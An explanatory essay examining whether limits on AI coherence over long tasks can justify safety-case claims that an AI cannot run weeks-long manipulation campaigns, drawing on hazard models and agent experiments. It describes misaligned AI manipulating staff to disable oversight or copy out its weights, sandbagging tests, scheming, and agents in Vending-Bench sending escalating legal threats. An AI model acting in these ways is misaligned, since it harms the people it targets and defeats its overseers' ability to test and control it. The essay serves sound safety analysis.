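# How Long Coherence Limits Can Support the Claim That an AI Cannot Run a Sustained Manipulation Campaign

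## The argument and the premises it depends on

Manipulation is one of the harms that people fear from conversational AI: a system might steer what someone believes or does by getting round that person's judgement. Some manipulation takes a single message. Some takes weeks of contact, during which the manipulator builds trust, remembers what has worked and keeps pushing toward the same end. A coherence-limit argument is a reason for thinking that a given AI system could not manage the long version, because it would lose hold of its goal or its plan along the way. Coherence in this sense means that an agent's actions stay consistent over many steps with one goal and one evolving plan. (An agent is an AI system that acts repeatedly, sending messages or running programs, where a plain chatbot answers and stops.)

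### Safety cases and inability arguments

Developers would use such an argument inside a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry of 1965, from which it spread to carmaking, healthcare and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the most capable general-purpose AI systems and divides a safety case into four parts. The first is an objective that defines "safe enough". The paper's example is a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. The second and third are the arguments that the system meets the objective and the evidence for those arguments. The fourth is the scope, which states the conditions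 under which the other parts hold and may include an expiry date. The developer has to show that the system is safe, since reviewers start by assuming it is unsafe.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the available arguments into four types, illustrated by four reasons a robber will not steal a diamond: he is an infant who cannot walk, he is in jail, he does not steal, or the head of the security firm has vouched for the diamond's safety. The infant represents an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the system could not cause the harm even if it tried. Clymer and colleagues rate the potential strength of inability arguments as "strong", provided the system is far from having the dangerous ability. They rate the scalability of these arguments as "weak" because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities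 as well.

The UK's AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI turned the idea into a template, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which uses cyberattacks as its example. The developer first lists risk models, such as the system helping a technical non-expert find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that stand in for the real attack, and shows that the system scores below a set level on them. Only the easiest risk models need testing, because a system that fails at those will very likely fail at harder ones. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* observes that anyone who cites a low score on a capability test as a sign of safety is implicitly making this argument.

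### Direct and indirect arguments

The clearest published version of the argument as applied to manipulation is the framework in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, July 2025). They consider an AI system working inside the company that built it and misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals contrary to those of its developers or users. They fear it could persuade employees to widen its access, switch off oversight or copy out its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model.

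There are two ways to show that an AI could not run a sustained manipulation campaign. In a direct argument, the developer puts the system through realistic attempts at the harm, with real people as targets, and shows that it fails. One pass mark, proposed as an example, is 99% confidence that the system succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. If a system succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the chance of seeing *n* failures in a row is 0.999 to the power *n*, so the developer would need about 4,600 attempts without a success to bring that chance below 1%. A well-funded laboratory might manage this with short conversations, but it looks close to impossible with campaigns that each last two weeks or more, even setting aside the ethics of the experiment.

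In an indirect argument, the developer shows that the system lacks some ability the harm requires. Dassanayake and colleagues name three such sub-capabilities for manipulation: situational awareness (understanding what it is and where it is running), strategic planning, and theory of mind (working out what other people believe and want, and so how they will react). Indirect arguments are appealing because testing these abilities takes far fewer resources than staging campaigns. But Dassanayake and colleagues consider them weaker than direct arguments, because they also assume that the list of sub-capabilities covers every mechanism the model might use to launch an attack. They advise developers to rely on direct arguments where possible and to use indirect ones as a supplement.

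Google DeepMind's published safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model gives some idea of how far that assumption can be relied on. The case concerned scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developer does not share. Google DeepMind argued that a scheming system would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm, and that this model did not have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), written by outside reviewers, cites two harms that needed no stealth. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024, and a bad software release in 2012 lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike failure meets it, and one counter-example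 is enough. The reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had not established the need for stealth. They found that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model does badly on the tasks tested, but weak support to the claim that it lacks the ability in real use.

### Manipulation, persuasion and campaigns

The strength of an inability argument also depends on which harm it addresses. Manipulation here means influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning, as opposed to persuasion by honest reasons. This definition follows work by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) counts an AI output as manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences, does so by exploiting cognitive biases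 or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) keeps this approach and distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which rearranges how the options appear. It treats deception, the deliberate planting of false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation.

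Rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues admit. For example, a fitness coach may cite sound medical evidence and shame the client about their body in the same session.

Dassanayake and colleagues define manipulation much more broadly. Their taxonomy includes bribery, blackmail and even rational persuasion, so long as the system uses it to bring about an outcome that is bad for the employee or the company. A developer who adopts the narrow definition has to address bribes and threats elsewhere in the safety case. The broad definition also covers harms that may need only one well-aimed message, and a limit on long-run coherence gives little assurance against those. A coherence-limit argument is naturally suited to campaigns, meaning manipulation of one or more people toward a fixed end, over many conversations and at least two weeks.

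### Horizon, context and memory

People often say that an AI system could not run a manipulation campaign because it "forgets" or "can't handle long tasks". These explanations conflate three properties that *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes. A task's horizon is the number of successive decisions or actions it requires. Context length is the amount of text a model can attend to at once. Long-term memory is the whole system's ability to keep information from one session available in later ones. Each can vary without the others. A system with a very large context window can still retain nothing between sessions, and a system with a small window can complete a long task if its software summarises as it goes.

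Suppose a manipulator chats with someone for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Every conversation fits easily into a modern context window, so a limit on context length is hardly an obstacle. Memory matters a great deal, because without it the manipulator would start each day knowing nothing about the person. Although the campaign lasts three weeks, it takes only about three and a half hours of conversation, plus any planning in between. Researchers measure a system's *time horizon* in working time (the hours a skilled person would need), not calendar time. It is the length of task that the system completes at a given success rate, usually half. It should be compared with the campaign's required horizon, which is the working time that the campaign demands of whoever runs it.

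Chen and colleagues also distinguish a model from its harness, the surrounding software that gives the model tools, memory, retries and a control loop. The same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. A claim about coherence therefore applies to a particular combination of model and harness, and we can infer little from it about the model alone.

### Five premises

Dassanayake and colleagues make the coherence-limit argument, though not under that name, when discussing their second sub-capability, strategic planning. This includes forming a plan of attack, adapting it after setbacks and pursuing it across separate conversations and copies of the model. They say that leading models "still struggle with long-term planning and competing objectives", citing Kwa and colleagues (2025) on how long a task AI systems can complete. They suggest that a developer could add similar evidence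 by showing that a system's actions match its plans poorly or that it drops its strategies over extended interactions. Elsewhere they judge that models of the time "probably lack the capability for sustained real-world manipulation campaigns", and that safety cases for those models could rest on inability. They also ask for conservative thresholds with a buffer for improvements that arrive during deployment.

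Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. The harm needs a campaign. Nothing shorter would bring it about.
2. The campaign needs coherence from the AI system itself. No person or other system supplies it.
3. The system's coherence falls short of what the campaign demands.
4. The tests behind premise 3 drew out the system's full ability.
5. Nothing that anyone adds after release closes the gap.

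The last three premises closely match the standard steps that Clymer and colleagues list for any inability argument. The first two introduce the additional assumption that an indirect argument makes.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If a developer is 95% confident of each and the premises fail independently, the developer can be 77% confident that all five are true (0.95 to the fifth power). If their failures never overlap, the figure falls to 75%. These are lower bounds on the confidence that the system is harmless, since it might still be harmless for some other reason. But they are far below the confidence needed to support the one-in-a-million annual risk that Dassanayake and colleagues use as an example of what a developer might tolerate. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as either true or false and leave assigning probabilities to later work.

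**Premise 1** is mostly a claim about people and institutions. It fails if someone shows that the same harm can follow from one conversation or a few. Dassanayake and colleagues partly concede this, noting that a model with sophisticated theory of mind but limited planning might still manipulate effectively in short interactions. The template's rule about testing the easiest risk models is also a problem for the premise, since weeks of work are not obviously the easiest way to get an employee to share a password. The premise is more plausible for harms that are slow by nature. In one of the framework's scenarios, a system gradually wears down a research team's attachment to its safety rules, which is hard to imagine happening in an afternoon.

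Whether **premise 2** holds depends on who the attacker is. In the framework, the AI acts alone, so if it cannot keep the plan, nobody can. The premise fails if a human fraudster is in charge, because the fraudster can remember the victim and the plan while the AI writes each day's message. Goemans and colleagues begin each of their risk models with a human threat actor, so a developer adapting their template to manipulation could hardly use premise 2. It can also fail without a human in charge. Dassanayake and colleagues describe many copies of a model nudging a team's thinking in the same direction, each arriving at the strategy without exchanging information with the others. They considered this beyond the abilities of 2025 models. A model with a constant bias might produce a similar effect without any strategy, though whether that would count as a campaign toward a fixed end is debatable.

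**Premise 3** is the argument's main empirical claim. It stops being true when the system's time horizon reaches the horizon the campaign requires, but trust in it should run out before then. The AI Security Institute notes that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold, because doubts about whether the tests reflect the real ability and whether the threshold is in the right place matter more. There is room for such errors when the system's horizon is a tenth of what the campaign requires, but very little when it is four fifths.

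A better result from the same model would refute **premise 4**. Goemans and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a test might understate a system's ability. The first is that the evaluators may not have tried hard enough. The most demanding standard has them refine prompts, tools and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) until performance stops improving. For campaigns, this would presumably mean training on examples of whole campaigns, which are hard to obtain. The second is that the system may be sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that models at the time could do this, but eight months later Dassanayake and colleagues cited documented instances.

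Premises 3 and 4 are connected because underperforming evenly across many different tests takes coherence. One method that Dassanayake and colleagues propose for catching sandbagging relies on this being hard for models. A system that lacks coherence is therefore less likely to have fooled its testers. But a system with more coherence than the tests suggest is also better able to produce misleading results, so both premises may be false together.

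**Premise 5** can fail if the released system gains a memory feature, a better harness, further training or wider permissions. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's case could not tell whether the "model" it covered included long-term memory and tool access. Leaving that unclear would almost defeat a coherence-limit argument, given what Chen and colleagues report about harnesses. Buhl and colleagues sketch one remedy, in which the developer allows in advance for a year of expected gains from better prompting and harnesses, then writes a new safety case once that allowance is used up. This assumes that the developer still controls the system. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot take them back, and anyone can build a new harness around them.

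### Which premise expires by itself

Premise 3 is the only one of the five that better models alone could make false. It would fail as soon as a developer released a model able to hold a plan for long enough. Premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 could stay true indefinitely if nobody learned anything new about how manipulation works, no human accomplice turned up, the testers did their job properly each time and nobody modified a released system.

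That needs one qualification, because Dassanayake and colleagues also discuss "super-persuasion", the ability to convince most people of any viewpoint within a single conversation. A model with that ability would be enough to make premise 1 false. They associate it with systems significantly more advanced than the current and near-future ones they mainly consider, and they call for research into early warning signs. Longer coherence does not require such an advance, and developers are already working toward it.

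Better models can threaten the premise, even though a safety case covers a particular system, because developers let results carry over to later models. According to the external reviewers, the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro says that if a model stays below the alert threshold for a dangerous capability, models developed before the next regular testing interval are assumed to stay below it too. Under a rule like that, a claim about one model's coherence is also applied to its successors.

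Limits on coherence are also an unusual basis for a safety argument, because almost everyone wants to remove them. A developer can try to keep a model ignorant of how to make a biological weapon and lose few customers, but no developer would deliberately keep an agent from finishing long jobs. Chen and colleagues call the gap between what models can do in one step and what they can reliably finish over many the primary bottleneck to lasting use of agents in the real world, and much of the literature they survey consists of attempts to close it. The external reviewers raised the same "fundamental concern" about Google DeepMind's case, that the company is trying to build many of the abilities whose absence the case relies on. They asked for such a case to include how long it remains valid and what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

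Safety engineers would regard this as ordinary upkeep. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment, whereas in other industries a safety case runs from the start of development until the system is retired. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test planes fail to crash. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what a maintained claim might look like, using a fictional robotics company that has an AI coding agent. The main claim runs for three months and applies to a stated model version, harness and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but not merge it into the product until the agent has passed the tests again. One of the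 example's three lines of argument is that the agent lacks the ability to scheme, and the authors already expect to drop that argument from any future version.

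## Theory: how errors add up over a long campaign

Premise 3 compares the system's time horizon with the horizon the campaign requires. A time horizon is usually the task length at which a system succeeds 50% of the time, so a system can still complete a campaign longer than its horizon, but less often. How much less often depends on how the chance of failure accumulates over the campaign.

### The constant-hazard model

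Kwa and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), introduced time horizons for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, by timing people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and testing AI models on them. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, then noticed a simple pattern in the results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task's working time. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. If it is constant, success declines in the same way as radioactivity, and the 50% horizon (T50) is the agent's half-life:

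S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon at success rate p is T50 × ln(p)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is about a third of T50, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

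Ord models a long task as a chain of subtasks, where failing any one of them fails the whole task. The model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The ratio between them is 0.25, while Ord's model predicts 0.32, a difference he considered within the margin of error. He took the fit as indirect evidence that agents of the time were bad at recovering from their mistakes.

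*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now have a T50 of up to 27 hours. Under the constant-hazard model, a model with a 27-hour T50 has a 2.5% chance of failing in each hour of work. Its 80% horizon is about 8.7 hours and its 99% horizon is about 23 minutes. Its success rate declines slowly on longer tasks, falling to 1% at about 179 hours of work and 0.1% at about 269 hours.

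### Why small gains in accuracy matter

The same arithmetic works in steps instead of hours. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, assume that an agent completes each step with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects an error. The number of steps it can complete with overall success rate s is then

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a run of about 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, that length rises to 693 steps, and at 99.99% to about 6,900. The achievable length grows a hundredfold while per-step accuracy rises by less than one percentage point, so someone watching only the per-step scores might conclude that the technology had stalled.

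Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps models could execute in one go, at 80% accuracy or better, on a simple task of looking up numbers and adding them. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If the formula holds, their error rates were about one in 9,800 steps and one in 1,900, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points in accuracy per step made the run five times as long.

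This is a problem for a coherence-limit argument, because a developer who tracks a system's accuracy on single messages or short conversations could see almost no change between two versions, even if one can sustain a campaign several times longer than the other.

### Recovery, checkpoints and written plans

Both formulas assume that errors are independent and fatal, and real agents depart from this in both directions.

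A model's errors can make later errors more likely. In another of their experiments, Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of five-letter words. The model received one word per turn and had to keep a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn, but without written-out reasoning, even the best of those tested fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made. Larger models were just as prone to this "self-conditioning" effect. Models trained to reason before answering did not show it, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. In the other models, deleting old history reduced the effect.

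An agent that can recover from errors stays coherent for longer. If it becomes newly able to notice and repair a fraction r of the errors that would otherwise have ended its run, its hazard falls by that fraction and its half-life rises from T50 to T50/(1 − r). Repairing half of these errors doubles the half-life, and repairing nine in ten multiplies it by ten. A measured T50 already includes any recovery the agent managed during the tests, so the formula applies only to later improvements.

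Checkpoints can have a larger effect. An agent with a T50 of 27 hours that works for 84 hours in 42 two-hour sessions has a 95% chance of completing each session, but only about a 12% chance of completing all 42. If it can detect a failed session and redo it once from a saved state, each session succeeds 99.7% of the time and the whole run about 90% of the time, without any improvement in the underlying model.

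Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, provides some evidence that restarting from a correct intermediate state reduces errors. Zhao had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, work through chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous answer. In 24-step chains, 697 of 800 runs got every step right. In 48-step chains, only 573 of 800 got the same first 24 steps right, mostly because the model had to find its numbers in longer lists. When Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and set the second half as a new task, the error rate fell back to roughly that of the short task. As Zhao points out, this requires an intermediate value that someone has verified.

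A manipulator has no such value to check and cannot make the target forget yesterday's conversation, so it mostly cannot redo a session once it has sent the messages. But it can draft a message several times and check it against notes before sending it. A written plan would also help, since an agent that has lost track of its aim can reread the plan at the start of the next session. The 12% and 90% figures are best read as the ends of a range. Where a real campaign falls between them depends on how many mistakes the agent can catch before the target sees them.

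### Six weeks at two speeds

All of these horizons are measured in working time. A six-week campaign at 15 minutes a day is 10.5 hours of work. Under the constant-hazard model, a system with a T50 of 27 hours would complete it about 76% of the time. At two hours a day, the campaign takes 84 hours of work and the success rate falls to about 12%. A claim such as "the system cannot sustain a six-week campaign" is therefore ambiguous unless the developer says how much work the six weeks contain, including any planning between conversations.

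Calendar time still matters, because the system has to carry its plan across every gap between sessions. The constant-hazard model has no term for this, but one way to add it is to assume that the system has a fixed probability of losing the plan at each gap. Six weeks of daily sessions have 41 gaps. A 1% chance of loss at each would cut the 76% to about 51%, and a 5% chance would cut it to about 9%. So a system with poor long-term memory might well fail at a slow campaign even if the total work is far below its horizon. A developer who relies on this argument is making a claim about memory and would need to test the system's memory.

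### Useful work and rare successes

An agent too unreliable for a customer can still concern a safety engineer. A company that wants an agent to finish an 84-hour project would consider a success rate of about 12% useless. But a fraudster who set the same agent on 1,000 people, with the same odds for each, would expect about 116 successes and lose little beyond computing time on the failures.

An inability claim has to bound these rare successes. To meet the example pass mark of 0.1% per attempt, a campaign must be about ten times as long as the system's T50, because ten halvings reduce the chance of success to just under 0.1%. Even at a 0.1% success rate, the chance of at least one success across 1,000 independent targets is 63%. A system whose horizon is four fifths of the required horizon falls short by the usual measure, but calling it "unable" would be plainly wrong because it still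 succeeds 42% of the time.

A system with a T50 of 27 hours would meet the pass mark only for campaigns of at least 269 hours, as calculated above. That is almost three years of conversation at 15 minutes a day, or about 19 weeks at two hours a day. Few manipulation campaigns would need that much conversation. To pass for the 10.5-hour campaign, a system would need a T50 of no more than 63 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 59 minutes, would have narrowly passed.

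A failed attempt might also expose the AI, for example if an employee reports a strange conversation. This risk matters when the AI acts alone inside a company, where the targets are few and talk to each other. But it is a reason to expect that someone will catch the AI, so it belongs in the part of the safety case about monitoring.

### The shape of the tail

The figures of 179 and 269 hours depend heavily on the constant-hazard assumption, and differences between targets are a good reason to doubt it. Suppose half the targets are wary, giving the system a half-life of about 12 hours, and half are trusting, giving it a half-life of 84 hours. Average success at 27 hours is still 50%. At 269 hours, it is about 5%, compared with 0.1% under a single half-life, and nearly all of those successes are with trusting people. Ord noted in a footnote to his original analysis that if tasks differ in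 their hazard, the average has a thicker tail than an exponential curve.

In February 2026 he withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

With k = 1, this is the constant-hazard model. With k below 1, the hazard appears to fall as the task continues. The estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for humans. METR's own curve, a third option, is logistic in the logarithm of task length, which gives S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T50)^β). When the slope β is 1, the 80% horizon is one quarter of T50, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

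The table applies all three curves to a system with a T50 of 27 hours.

| Curve | Success at 10.5 hours | Success at 84 hours | 99% horizon | Falls to 1% at | Falls to 0.1% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 76% | 12% | 23 minutes | 179 hours | 269 hours |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 67% | 25% | 1.4 minutes | 634 hours | 1,246 hours |
| Logistic in log time, β = 1 | 72% | 24% | 16 minutes | 2,673 hours | 26,973 hours |

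The three curves roughly agree on the short campaign. On the 84-hour campaign, both alternatives give about twice the chance of success that the constant-hazard model does. The curves disagree by a factor of 100 at the 0.1% level, which is the level an inability claim needs. Ord reports that the Weibull and logistic curves fit the data about equally well, even though their 99% horizons differ about twentyfold. It would be hard to test which curve is right, because a single 2,673-hour task would take a person more than a working year. A developer who uses the constant-hazard model to argue for inability has chosen the model of the three that most favours that claim.

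Zhao shows that a k below 1 does not establish that agents get steadier as they go, or that a campaign which survives its first weeks is likely to continue. Any logistic curve of this kind with a slope of 1 or less could also come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. Using repeated runs of the same tasks, Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard within tasks, and some evidence of a rising one for several leading models. The second result assumes that the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short task, and the arithmetic experiment shows that this can be false. The dispute does not affect the average success rate, because the thick tail is present under either explanation. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem whether any general theory can predict long-run reliability.

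The T50 is uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A T50 of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, and the constant-hazard model's estimate of the chance that the 84-hour campaign succeeds would range from 0.7% to 39%.

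Time horizons measured on software tasks may not carry over to social ones. Ord notes that METR's original tasks were all automatically scorable and involved no interaction with other agents, whereas a manipulation campaign consists almost entirely of such interaction. METR's newer tests include some that call for judgement, and models did worse on those. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. This suggests that the horizon for manipulation may be shorter than 27 hours. On the other hand, a single wrong line can break a program, while people forgive a forgotten name or an odd remark. If most slips in conversation are harmless, the hazard per hour could be much lower than in software.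 We can't tell from theory which effect is larger.

### Random and systematic failure

So far a failure has meant any run that misses its goal, but it also matters whether an agent fails in the same way each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

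They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. The paper's measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and a model whose errors are entirely inconsistent scores 1. In a safety case, coherence instead concerns whether the actions within one run keep serving one plan.

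The tests covered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about safety-related behaviour. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions tend to take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. The longer runs were again more error-incoherent, though about equally accurate.

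Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were equally or less consistent, though those results were quite noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected from statistics. The researchers note that this is impractical for an agent acting in the world, which usually cannot reset the situation and try again.

Critics objected mainly to what the measure leaves out. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as highly incoherent, yet it hardly ever errs. He also argues that the results on model size tended to count against the paper's emphasis. In the comments on his post, one of the researchers agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and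 that some of the claimed implications went too far. Another defended the link between incoherence and task length as extremely robust, and Hägele and colleagues kept it as their main finding when they revised their blog post.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the available answers than a short one can. If so, longer runs would vary more because of the questions, whatever the model. Longer reasoning would still correlate with more variation, but the correlation would no longer show that long reasoning makes models erratic.

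The first difficulty for a safety case is that error-incoherence is a share of the error and doesn't measure how much error there is. A system that completes 99.9% of its campaigns could still score 1, so the finding cannot establish premise 3, even if every criticism of it is mistaken.

Random failure may even make an inability claim harder to defend. Suppose a system succeeds in 12% of campaigns. If each outcome is random, a manipulator who can approach the same person ten times under different names has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. If the system instead always succeeds with 12% of people and always fails with the rest, approaching the same person again doesn't improve the odds. METR's data show some of this second pattern. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs on a task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if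 the runs were independent. This does not contradict Hägele and colleagues, who measured the make-up of errors, not how often runs agree on pass or fail. Developers should therefore report results for each type of target as well as the average.

The finding is more reassuring about a misaligned system acting alone. If its departures from what its developers intended vary from run to run, many copies over many weeks are unlikely to keep pushing toward the same hidden goal. One of the researchers made roughly this argument in reply to RobertM. The evidence for it is indirect because the measure works only when there is a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. The finding is not reassuring when a human fraudster supplies the goal, because manipulation is then the assigned task and better training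 at following instructions should reduce both kinds of error.

Another response, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026), predicts that most of the measured inconsistency comes from agents losing track of information from much earlier, and that repeating the goal just before a decision would fix it. The post proposes this as a test but reports no results. If the prediction is right, a slow campaign is an easy case for an AI system, because the software can give the model the goal and the plan again every morning.

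## Controlled agent runs: where coherence fails and what memory and training repair

Giving a model its goal and plan again every morning is one of several repairs for lost coherence. How well these repairs work depends on how the model fails without them. Most of the experiments that made coherence look like a lasting limit date from 2025.

### The vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had AI agents run a simulated vending-machine business. The two, who founded the agent-testing company Andon Labs, chose a job whose individual steps are all easy, so that failures would mostly reflect a loss of coherence over time.

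The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It must find wholesalers, order stock by email, fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula determines how much customers buy at each price. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, which usually takes five to ten hours and about 25 million tokens (fragments of text, usually slightly shorter than a word). The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save any amount of information in a notepad and two databases.

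Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its net worth grew in only three of the five runs, and in at least one it sold nothing. GPT-4o ended with $335 on average, less than it started with. Every model, on average, stopped making sales before its run ended.

Most breakdowns began when an agent tried to stock goods on the morning of their confirmed delivery date, before they had arrived, and got an error. A person would have waited a few hours, but the agents treated the error as a crisis. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its actions instead of performing them.

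Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly accused a simulated supplier of keeping its money without sending the goods. It emailed him legal threats every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. This is hard to describe as a simple loss of coherence, because although Haiku had given up on selling drinks, it pressed the same person with the same demand for weeks.

Recovery was rare but did happen. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed and spent hundreds of messages doing nothing useful. It then noticed the date on a delivery email and started selling again.

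### Did the agents run out of room?

Backlund and Petersson concluded that long input could not fully explain why sales stopped. Across nine models, they found almost no correlation between the day sales stopped and the day the 30,000-token context window filled up (r = 0.167). Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window was full.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and filled its context window on day 111. Excluding that model, the published figures for the other eight give a correlation of about 0.81. Part of this higher correlation may be an artefact, since an agent that lets simulated days pass quickly will reach both events later in the simulation. But the data don't rule out a link between a full window and a later breakdown.

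A separate experiment better supports their conclusion. Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and that model, at least, did worse with larger windows.

### Holding a goal under pressure

An agent can run a business badly while still pursuing its assigned goal, so researchers also test for goal drift, the tendency to move away from that goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the standing instructions given at the start) set a goal of either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions, and the available stocks forced a choice between the two. The agents then received emails and news articles containing arguments for the other goal, but no orders to switch. The drift score ran from 0, meaning that the agent kept to its goal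 as well as it did without this pressure, to a maximum of 1.

When the system prompt just stated a profit goal, the four models ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Adding two sentences that told the agent profit was its only goal and it should ignore emissions nearly eliminated the drift.

In a harder version of the test, the agent had to pursue profit as a means to an end until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. This resembles a manipulation campaign more closely, because a manipulator that spends weeks being good company faces a similar switch when it has to make its request. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with a first phase of 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens.

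Across the models, failing to sell old holdings was more common than buying the wrong new ones. The equivalent failure in a manipulation campaign would be staying friendly with the target but never making the request.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's past replies with random text, drift rose with the number of such replies. The researchers call this suggestive evidence that agents copy the pattern of their own history, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

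If they are right, the habit could help a campaign that applies the same gentle pressure every day, because the history is full of examples of the right behaviour and copying them keeps the agent on course. It would hinder a campaign that depends on a change of approach.

### Conversations that unfold in pieces

A third group of experiments tests models in multi-turn conversation. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same tasks both with complete instructions in one message and with the details spread over several turns. Performance across six kinds of task was 39% lower on average when the details were spread out. The models lost some of their best-case ability, but mostly they became less reliable. Once they went wrong, they tended not to recover.

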